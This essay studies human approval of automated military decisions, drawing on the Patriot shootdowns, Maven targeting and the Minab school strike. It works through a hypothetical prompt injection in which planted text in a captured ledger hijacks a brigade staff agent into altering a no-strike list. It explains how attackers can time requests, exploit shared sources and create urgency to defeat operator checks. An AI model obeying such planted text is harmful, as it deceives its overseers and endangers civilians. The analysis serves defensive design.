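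Planted instructions are exogenous by design, and an attacker can also choose which errors to cause. In Douglass and colleagues' trial, pairs of nurses caught every wrong vial and a third of the wrong doses, so they would catch about 67% of errors overall if the two were equally common. An attacker who knew this would use only wrong doses, and the catch rate would fall to 33%. ISMP calculates that a check that catches 95% of errors cuts their number twentyfold. This holds for a random mixture of errors, but not against an attacker, who will look for the 5% that get through.

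Hospitals do face one kind of deliberate adversary, staff who steal opioids, and Fylan and colleagues note that double checks also serve to prevent this theft. In that role, the second nurse is mainly a witness. A thief has to fool or recruit a colleague standing at the same cupboard, and risks their career if the attempt fails. An enemy who plants text in a ledger, however, loses nothing when an operator refuses the agent's request, and can try again in the next document.

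Deriving the answer first therefore protects against an attacker only when the operator uses a source that the attacker couldn't write to. It would have exposed the false address for the casualty list, because the order and the directory belong to the brigade. It would fail for the clinic if the operator looked up the location in the captured ledger, even if they did so independently. Bybit's three signers failed in the same way, because they all relied on one web page. Civil affairs is a better source, but an enemy could have telephoned that office a month earlier, posing as the clinic's director, to report the move. For a change to the no-strike list, the operator should also ask how civil affairs learned of the move and whether anyone has seen the clinic since.

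## Patriot missile crews in 2003: approval within seconds

An operator with ten minutes to decide can telephone civil affairs, but crews of the US Army's Patriot missile system often have a minute or less. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, they shot down two friendly aircraft within 11 days and killed three airmen. Several inquiries examined what the crews saw and why they believed it.

Patriot's radar tracks objects, and its software classifies each one, for instance as an aircraft or a missile. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who began working on the system in the late 1970s, describes its two operating modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so this mode has an approval gate. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so hesitating has the same effect as approving.

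### A symbol for a missile

Late on March 22, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began its descent, a Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Patriot sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

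The crew could not see why the symbol was wrong. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria were based on the many types in use worldwide rather than on the threat from Iraq, so a descending jet could meet them. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used unencrypted IFF codes, but nobody had loaded them into this battery's equipment. Much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of who was flying where.

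The inquiry puts the decision time at about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The two figures may start from different moments, but neither source explains the gap. A minute might have been enough for the crew to radio the next battery, while ten seconds would barely have allowed a second look at the symbol.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But people who believe a missile is about to hit them have a strong reason not to wait.

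The sources don't make clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes the crew deciding to engage, while the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, calls Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic". Either way, the crew could have prevented the launch. US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

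### "Bring your launchers to ready"

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any battery fired. According to Hawley's 2017 account, they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This improvised approval gate failed on April 2.

That day, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, the officer controlling the batteries from battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor then searched for its target with its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

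The tactical director had approved one action but set off another because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what the order would do in that mode. No attacker had falsified a display, as in the Bybit theft. An approval prompt can also mislead an operator about what an approval will do. If the brigade's operator approves "Prepare message to field hospital" while a standing rule lets the agent send any prepared message, the agent will send the message without asking again.

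Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs somewhat. In it, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Both accounts may describe the same order, since readying the launchers was enough to fire them, but they differ on what the officer intended.

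The agreement between the batteries was weak evidence if the same cause had misled both. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, suggested in MIT Technology Review that neighbouring batteries had interfered with one another. If so, placing more batteries close together could have produced more false reports and more apparent confirmation of them.

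The two operators inside each battery were not independent either. An executive at Patriot manufacturer Raytheon said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that in heavy fighting both soldiers have "exactly the same display up" and confirm targets together. Like Bybit's signers, they could catch each other's slips but not an error in the information they both saw.

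Some crews got a warning from outside the display. The Register (2004) quotes a witness who was in a command post where everyone was staring at their screens when a Raytheon technician burst through the door and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!"

US batteries fired on 11 targets in the war, and two of them, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The share of false targets that crews caught can't be calculated from this, because the total leaves out the ones they didn't fire on. There were evidently some, since the witness says in a longer extract from his or her account, in the AI Incident Database, that Patriot sometimes identified friendly aircraft as incoming missiles and sometimes showed missiles where there was nothing.

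### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot's main task was missile defense, and the Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, none of which caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there were millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare fault could kill someone.

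The table shows how much this ratio matters. It assumes that the software recognises all nine real missiles and makes at most one mistake per flight. The error rates are invented, except the one in the third row, which is chosen to match the two aircraft that crews actually shot down.

| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
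| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 69% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 82% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

Software that classifies 99.9% of friendly flights correctly would still raise more than four false alarms for every real one. In a massed missile attack, where most objects on the screen are hostile, the same software's alarms would nearly always be correct. The board concluded that Patriot's automatic protocol suited such attacks but was a poor match for this war.

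A crew could have allowed for this only by weighing the symbol alongside the fact that the sky was crowded, but their training discouraged that. According to the British inquiry, the Army taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and did not focus on teaching them to identify false alarms.

### What the inquiries blamed

Central Command attributed the Tornado's loss to its failed transponder, and a working encrypted reply would have prevented the launch. The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the battery's isolation. The inquiry's explanation seems better, because transponders fail and a safeguard against shooting friendly aircraft has to allow for that. The Defense Science Board noted that exercises had repeatedly shown that the encrypted IFF system performed poorly,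 and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The board also criticised the assumption that air defence systems routinely shared information. In practice, a battery on the battlefield could be "very much alone". The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control over Patriot's actions.

Hawley led the Army's study of the human side of the accidents. His 2007 report traces them to decisions made long before the war. Designers automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest, without testing whether people could do so. Earlier trials had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not reflect this. After the 1991 Gulf War, in which Patriot seemed to succeed against Iraqi missiles, the Army came to trust it without question. Crews practised fixed drills until they were good at them, and mistook that for being ready for combat.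 The Army's board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews with so little training.

Hawley blames automation bias. He had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, so he had a stake in this explanation. An investigation also can't show what differently trained crews would have done. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised training crews to trust the system.

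Automation bias may not explain every step, however. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a hostile symbol, no IFF reply and almost no way to check either, so even a sceptical operator might have fired. More control would have helped that crew only if they also had better information. Hawley makes a similar point in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), where he writes that people control such a system only if they can find out what is happening around them and have the expertise to understand it. These requirements roughly match the fourth of the five conditions, that the operator can tell when an action is wrong.

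### What changed, and what didn't

The first response came after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this to work. There were no more Patriot launches in that phase of the war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to intercept, so the rule was never tested against one.

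The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a target. It has the same effect as putting launchers on standby, without the drawbacks. The Army also increased oversight of firing decisions, began training crews on incidents like those of 2003, and taught them to question the system's classifications. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure.

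It is less clear whether these changes reduced mistakes. In a 2006 test of new Patriot software, Hawley's team found that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". His 2011 article quotes the Pentagon's testing director as saying that Patriot now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley reported that by 2017 the Army still had not substantially lengthened the training and was moving operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

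Hawley estimates that an operator needs several years of full-time work to reach even journeyman level. When two Patriot batteries defended the Al Udeid air base in Qatar against Iranian missiles in June 2025, the oldest of their roughly 44 soldiers was a 28-year-old captain, according to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Salvo In U.S. Military History Launched Defending Al Udeid*. Few of those soldiers can have had many years at the controls, although young crews can be skilled and this kind of attack calls for automation.

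Other services make similar mistakes. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army's approach to automation with the Navy's, and describe the Patriot force as biased towards the system. Yet in December 2024 the Navy's cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two friendly jets over the Red Sea. One jet was hit, and its crew ejected. The other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators found the commanding officer had "low situational awareness" and the team had suffered from rushed training and failed equipment.

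### A crew that distrusted the machine, and an officer who was right to

Teaching operators to doubt the machine can also lead to deaths. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* gives this as an example of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's output even when it is right. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgment. The ship's data showed the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. An accurate approval prompt offers little protection if people under such pressure misread it.

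On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet command centre when satellites reported the launch of an American missile, and then four more. An attack seemed plausible because, as *Army of None* recounts, three weeks earlier Soviet forces had shot down an airliner with 269 people aboard, and the country was on alert for retaliation. Petrov doubted the warning and correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

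In interviews years later, Petrov explained that a real first strike would surely involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and did not fully trust it. Ground radar, which worked separately, showed nothing, and none of this knowledge came from the warning display.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked all three kinds of knowledge. They had trained on generic threats, so they had little idea what an Iraqi attack should look like. The Army had taught them to trust the system. And because their communications equipment was missing, they were cut off from most other sources. Petrov's judgement was admirable, but an organisation can decide in advance whether its operators will have such knowledge.

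The brigade's operator could have some of the same knowledge. An officer who has visited the clinic knows where it was, the headquarters can teach its staff that agents get hijacked, and civil affairs can provide a separate check, as the ground radar did. These kinds of knowledge are not equally useful against an attacker. Petrov's expectation about the size of an attack helped him because the false alarm was an accident. An enemy who knew how Soviet officers reasoned could have begun with five missiles, just as a careful attacker will make a hijacked request look like a routine correction. An operator who doubts the machine still doesn't know which request to refuse. The separate source is the most dependable of the three, as long as the enemy can't influence it.

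### Experiments with military decisions

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how often people follow a machine's bad advice, which one success and a few disasters can't show. They tested 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft in a military scenario, then received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers also varied how much testing or training the adviser was said to have had.

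People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course on AI agents could make operators more trusting without teaching them when to doubt.

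Horowitz and Kahn argued that the general public could stand in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to perform such a task differently. The later West Point study gives some reason to doubt this. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy did the same experiment, and they followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country sample.

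Military education could be the cause, since all cadets study decision-making and the responsible use of AI. But the researchers acknowledge they can't prove it, and there are other explanations. The public had answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used tools such as ChatGPT. The comparison was also mostly with countries other than the United States. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of the 529 invited, and West Point had already selected them for ability. They were also students answering a survey that took a median of 12 minutes, not officers on duty.

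Experience with one machine may have the opposite effect. *What is Human in Judgment?* cites a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot crews who had seen the system work, and had practised only drills in which it was right, were gaining this kind of experience. An operator whose agent has made hundreds of good requests is gaining it too. General knowledge of how AI fails seems more likely to help than long, trouble-free use of one system.

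Neither experiment tested time pressure, the condition that most distinguished the Patriot crews. Horowitz and Kahn left it out because they thought earlier research had settled that time limits increase automation bias. They are probably right about the direction of the effect, but that isn't enough to estimate what share of attacks an officer would catch with ten seconds to answer, or with sixty. A headquarters could measure this by planting harmless fake attacks and varying how long its operators have to answer.

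### When the attacker sets the deadline

In Iraq, no enemy planned the transponder failure or the radar's false report of a missile. An attacker who hijacks an agent can rush the operator on purpose. The attacker might plant text saying that a medical convoy leaves in two minutes and needs a new route approved. Or the enemy might shell the headquarters just as the agent reaches the planted page, so that the operator has to review the malicious request during a real emergency.

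Suppose an operator has no time to check a request. Let *q* be the chance that it is hijacked, *H* the harm from approving a hijacked request, and *R* the harm from refusing a legitimate one. Approving does less harm on average if *H*/*R* is less than (1 − *q*)/*q*. If one request in 600 is hijacked, this means approving does less harm as long as *H* is less than 599 times *R*. Even for an operator free of automation bias, approving without a check is then reasonable unless a hijacked request could cause a disaster.

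But an attacker who wants to prevent checking will choose the urgent requests. If only ten of the 600 are too urgent to check, and the hijacked one is among them, *q* rises to one in ten and the limit falls to nine. Urgency should therefore make the operator far more reluctant to approve a request, whereas the Patriot crews had learned to respond to it by firing sooner.

The brigade has a large advantage over those crews because most of a staff agent's requests can be delayed. The crews had to respond before a possible missile arrived, and if it was real, *R* could include their own deaths. If the clinic really has moved, correcting the no-strike list an hour late leaves the new site unprotected for that hour, but the brigade can reduce that harm by protecting both sites until someone has checked. Approving a false move leaves the clinic exposed indefinitely. Because *H* is that much larger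 than *R*, the operator should refuse or hold the request whenever there is no time to check.

The brigade should set the gate to keep a request blocked if nobody answers in time, which is the reverse of Patriot's automatic mode. Software outside the agent should take any deadline from the brigade's own schedule, because a deadline in the agent's description may come from the enemy. For the few actions that can't wait, such as isolating an infected server, the brigade has to arrange in advance for independent evidence to appear on the operator's screen, because the operator will have no time to look for it during the emergency.

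*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report on military AI by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, similarly calls vulnerability to adversaries a design problem rather than an operator problem. It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in use. Patriot's history supports most of this. The Army was able to add Weapon Safe after the system had been in service for two decades, but found it much harder to provide longer training and steadier crews.

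## Approving AI-proposed targets at high volume

Patriot crews had seconds to judge one object on a screen. Officers who approve planned air strikes usually have hours or days, but they may have hundreds of targets to review. AI systems now help produce both the targets and the descriptions that these officers read.

### From detection to strike order

A target usually starts as something a sensor or informant has picked up, such as trucks that park beside a warehouse every night. Analysts work out what the site is, record its coordinates and explain what a strike would achieve. They then nominate it for attack. In a step called vetting, intelligence staff check whether the evidence supports the nomination. Lawyers consider whether the laws of war and the rules of engagement allow the strike. Other staff estimate the harm to civilians, partly by comparing the coordinates with a no-strike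 list. A commander then approves or rejects the target.

Staff can skip vetting because US doctrine treats it as optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times and others.

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, brings many of these steps onto one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), computer-vision models search drone and satellite pictures for likely targets and draw a yellow box around each one. A user selects a box, compares the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target, and orders the strike from the same screen. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, connected Maven to 179 data sources. Anthropic's Claude has supplied Maven's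 language-model functions. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), Maven can go through libraries of intelligence reports and draft summaries or possible courses of action.

An approver can easily compare the label on a yellow box with the picture inside it. A summary of 40 intelligence reports is much harder to check, because the approver has to read the reports to find out what it omits. Nobody could read everything that the models handle. At the busiest point of the 2026 war with Iran, Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens in a day, or very roughly 15 billion words of input and output. Reading that much in a day would take about 125,000 people working eight hours each.

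### 13,000 targets in 38 days

The US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on February 28, 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in May that the military had used Maven to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) relays a claim from the book *Project Maven* that the program has raised the pace of targeting to 5,000 targets a day. The last column below is calculated from these rates.

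| Period or claim | Targets per day | Average time between targets |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | over 1,000 | under 86 seconds |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 | 2.9 to 4.8 minutes |
| Average over 38 days | 342 | 4.2 minutes |
| Claim in *Project Maven* | 5,000 | 17 seconds |

These intervals don't measure how long reviewers spent on each target, because several people can review targets at once and staff prepared many of the targets before the war. The officials quoted in these accounts don't say how many people approved targets or how long each approval took.

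The best-known staffing figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, not from Iran. CSIS quotes an assessment that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people working 12 hours each had handled 1,000 targets, they would have had about 14 minutes of labour per target to cover every step from detection to approval, compared with 24 hours for a staff of 2,000.

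Estimates of how much Maven sped up the campaign are hard to reconcile. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry say the pace was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion. Both can be right only if they use different baselines. The 2003 force had far more staff, so Maven may have reduced the labour needed more than it increased the pace.

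It is also unclear how much Claude itself did. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS credits Maven as a whole with helping to strike them, and says that its vision models detect objects. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. A language model that ranks existing targets has a smaller role than one that proposes new ones, but its ranking can still determine what a busy commander sees first.

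Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a March post quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. The statement does not specify what evidence people examine before they decide.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cites reports of at least 175 deaths, about 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead.

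Military investigators made a preliminary finding that an American Tomahawk missile strike was responsible, according to The New York Times (2026). The Pentagon had not released the investigators' report by late September, so most of the explanation comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

The school building was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Just Security, between 2013 and 2016 the school was fenced off from the compound, watchtowers were removed, and three public entrances and a painted sports field were added. The Defense Intelligence Agency's record still labelled the building as part of the compound. Central Command officers reportedly drew up coordinates from that record without checking it against current imagery.

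One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a tool that was not connected to the official target database. The senators' letter cites reports that staff reviewed the site several more times without updating the database. If each reviewer started from a record that already listed the site as military, their checks were primed, as the nurses' checks were. According to The Decoder, the database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

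The target-development software warned that the intelligence was old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to three sources in a CNN report summarised by The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and Common Dreams. Senior commanders went ahead anyway. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* cites two sources who attributed this to "expediency".

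These warnings were true, unlike the screen that misled Bybit's signers, but they may have been too general to help. Analysts could not update all the old records before the war began. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, a commander could not tell from it which one was now a school. The warning would have resembled the security alarms that correctly report a condition everyone has come to accept.

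The commanders could still have postponed the flagged targets or checked them earlier, since the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. As a hypothetical example, if 500 targets needed a new check and each check took two hours, 25 analysts working eight hours a day would have finished in five days.

### Whether AI contributed

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target, according to Air Force Times. Early reporting suggested a human mistake. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), reprinting The Washington Post, reported that the strike probably resulted from an intelligence error on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign.

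A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. Erfan (2026) summarises it in a partisan newsletter, under the overstated headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. According to the summary, officials involved in the unreleased review named overreliance on AI as one contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts. Maven had reduced the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

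Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

The two explanations are compatible. No public evidence shows that a model misidentified an image of the school as a naval base. But people may have checked less because they thought the software was checking, which would be an omission error of the kind Skitka found among students using an automated aid. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI can amplify existing failures without creating the faulty intelligence. Lawfare likewise attributes the problem to the Defense Department's practices rather than to the mere use of AI.

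Staff cuts had also removed people whose job was to look for civilians. Central Command had one person working on preventing civilian casualties when the war began, according to Schwartz's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school*, which cites NPR. According to Erfan's summary, there had previously been ten, and no such specialist reviewed the Minab site. If that one person had reviewed 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift, they would have had about 29 seconds for each.

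The military may also have been slow to learn from the strike, and approvers can't adjust their judgement to errors they haven't been told about. Cohen's sources said that, as of early July, Central Command had not ordered the usual final stage of damage assessment, and that it restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders avoid further mistakes. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

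### Lavender and the 20-second check

Two years earlier, accounts of an Israeli system described much shorter checks. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender'* in +972 Magazine. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. One officer described their own contribution as a "stamp of approval".

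According to these officers, the army accepted Lavender's lists after staff checked a sample by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Confirming that a target was a man, however carefully the officer did it, would catch an error only where Lavender had marked a woman. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks would take about 206 hours, compared with more than 12,000 hours at 20 minutes each.

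The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers' accounts contradict the denial, but the military could still have had the rule, since officers may rarely carry out an examination that the rules require. Nurses at the Sydney children's hospital were also required to make independent checks, but did so for only 1% of the doses the rule covered.

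The accounts of six insiders are substantial evidence that hasty approvals happened, but one reporter selected and interviewed all six, and the 20-second figure is a recollection rather than a measurement. Records of when officers opened and approved each file could settle how long approvals took, but the military has not published any.

### When an agent prepares the options

Breaking Defense reports that Maven's users already build semi-autonomous agents for routine tasks. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, June 2026) describes a tool that would bring agents closer to the commander's decision, and notes continuing concerns about how much power such agents have and who governs them.

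An agent can decide which reports to open, which to leave out and which options to present. If the same planted text has influenced every option, choosing among them is no protection, though a commander who gets four options may feel more in control than one who gets a single recommendation. To avoid the text's influence, the commander would have to reject all four or ask someone who hasn't read them.

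Witnesses told Congress on September 16 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The coding experiment supports their point, since testers were free to refuse the dangerous command but seldom did.

*Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) argues for giving agents more freedom. The military would treat them as subordinates who act on a commander's intent even when they can't reach the commander, while people remain responsible for the risk. Units would first test each agent on the tasks it will do. Nichols notes that Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task on all six tries but twice failed a task that takes a person ten seconds, so a general reputation for competence is a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular task.

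A commander who is responsible for the risk has a reason to be careful and can be held accountable afterwards, but this responsibility doesn't help the commander recognise a bad target.

Test results can go out of date quickly. Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon requires new frontier models to be adopted within 30 days of release. They also report that it increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in staff to evaluate them. An officer who has spent months learning where one model makes mistakes may have to start again with the next.

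### The case for speed

Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, makes the best argument for faster targeting. He said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before tools like Maven, staff spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. Software that collects the data could give people more time to think. Stanley similarly argues that machines should process data quickly while people supply context and legal judgement, and that each should catch the other's mistakes.

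Suppose a target used to take ten hours of work, with 18 minutes spent on analysis and the rest on collecting information. If software did all the collecting, a headquarters could spend the full ten hours analysing each target, or keep the analysis at 18 minutes and handle 33 times as many targets. Which it does depends on how many targets the commander demands. The first day of Epic Fury suggests that much of the time saved went into handling more targets, though officials have published too little to show how much.

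Speed has other benefits. A mobile missile launcher may leave before a slow process ends, and quicker updates could prevent strikes based on old information. Some targeting experts suggested to the Los Angeles Times that targets be automatically compared with public maps. This might well have caught the mistake in Minab, because the school had its own website and its playground was visible from above. CSET finds that the main obstacle to military decision software is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. Connecting the tool that held the 2019 note would have helped, but each new connection gives an enemy another place to plant text.

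None of this shows that human judgement is sufficient at the pace the software allows. The Pentagon could test this by planting known errors in realistic target files.

### What the rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. The version issued in January 2023 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves, but weapons that engage only targets chosen by a person generally don't need that review. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would not cover the offensive agents that Army Cyber Command wants.

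Maven advises people who choose targets and is not itself a weapon, so the directive gives little guidance on how they should review Maven's advice. The directive is also department policy rather than a statute, so the Secretary of Defense can change it. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon set up a board in January 2026 that can waive non-statutory requirements for AI, including some for testing.

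Whatever software a military uses, the laws of war require it to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence in Minab shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. Staff can check more before a strike they have planned for weeks than before one on a launcher about to fire.

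Neither the directive nor this legal duty sets a minimum time for an approval, a minimum amount of original evidence the approver must see, or a maximum number of targets per approver. A fixed minimum time could delay an urgent strike, and staff might treat it as all the time a target deserves. A limit on workload seems easier to defend. Aviation regulators cap pilots' flying hours even though pilots don't all become unsafe after the same number of hours.

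Suppliers have also tried to set limits. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic is challenging that label in court. A ban on full autonomy would not cover a strike that a person approves, even if the approval takes only 20 seconds.

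### The clinic becomes a target

No public account of Epic Fury, the Minab strike or Lavender describes a prompt injection. The reported causes of the errors were outdated records, hurried reviews and, in Lavender's case, wrong ratings by the system. A military that suffered such an attack would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that none has happened.

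Suppose the attack on the brigade's staff agent worked. An operator approved the change to the no-strike list, which now protects the ammunition depot but not the clinic. Three days later, a drone films trucks delivering supplies to the clinic at night, and vision software marks the building as a possible depot. A second agent, which nobody has hijacked, writes the nomination: "Supply depot, active at night, no protected site within 500 metres." It took the claim about protected sites from the altered list.

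| Reviewer | Original evidence they see | What they take from a summary or record | Could they recognise the clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery analyst | Drone video | The software's label | Yes, if patients or a medical emblem are visible |
| Intelligence officer who vets the target | Source reports, if they open them | The agent's summary | Yes, if an older report names the clinic |
| Analyst who estimates civilian harm | Map of buildings | The no-strike list | Probably not |
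| Lawyer | None, unless they ask | The nomination and the harm estimate | Probably not |
| Commander | None, unless they ask | A one-page summary with four approvals | Probably not |

None of the five approvers sees the captured ledger. If each had independent evidence and a 30% chance of recognising the clinic, together they would catch the mistake 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). If only the first two have such evidence, the chance drops to 51%. If the brigade also skips vetting because it is optional, the chance drops to 30%. A commander who sees the remaining approvals may still feel well protected.

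Only the operator who approved the change to the list saw the hijacked action. By the time the nomination reaches the commander, every program is working as designed, so a tool that looks for hijacked agents would find nothing wrong.

A rule to recheck old intelligence would have flagged the school in Minab, but it would not flag the clinic, because the forged entry is three days old and may be the newest fact in the file. The nomination should therefore show what the entry replaced and why. Here it would show that a clinic stood on the site until Tuesday and that the evidence it moved is a captured enemy ledger. Software could also block any strike near a site that was on the list within the past year until someone confirms, from a source the enemy can't write to, that no patients or pupils are there. This would delay some strikes on places that clinics and schools have really left.
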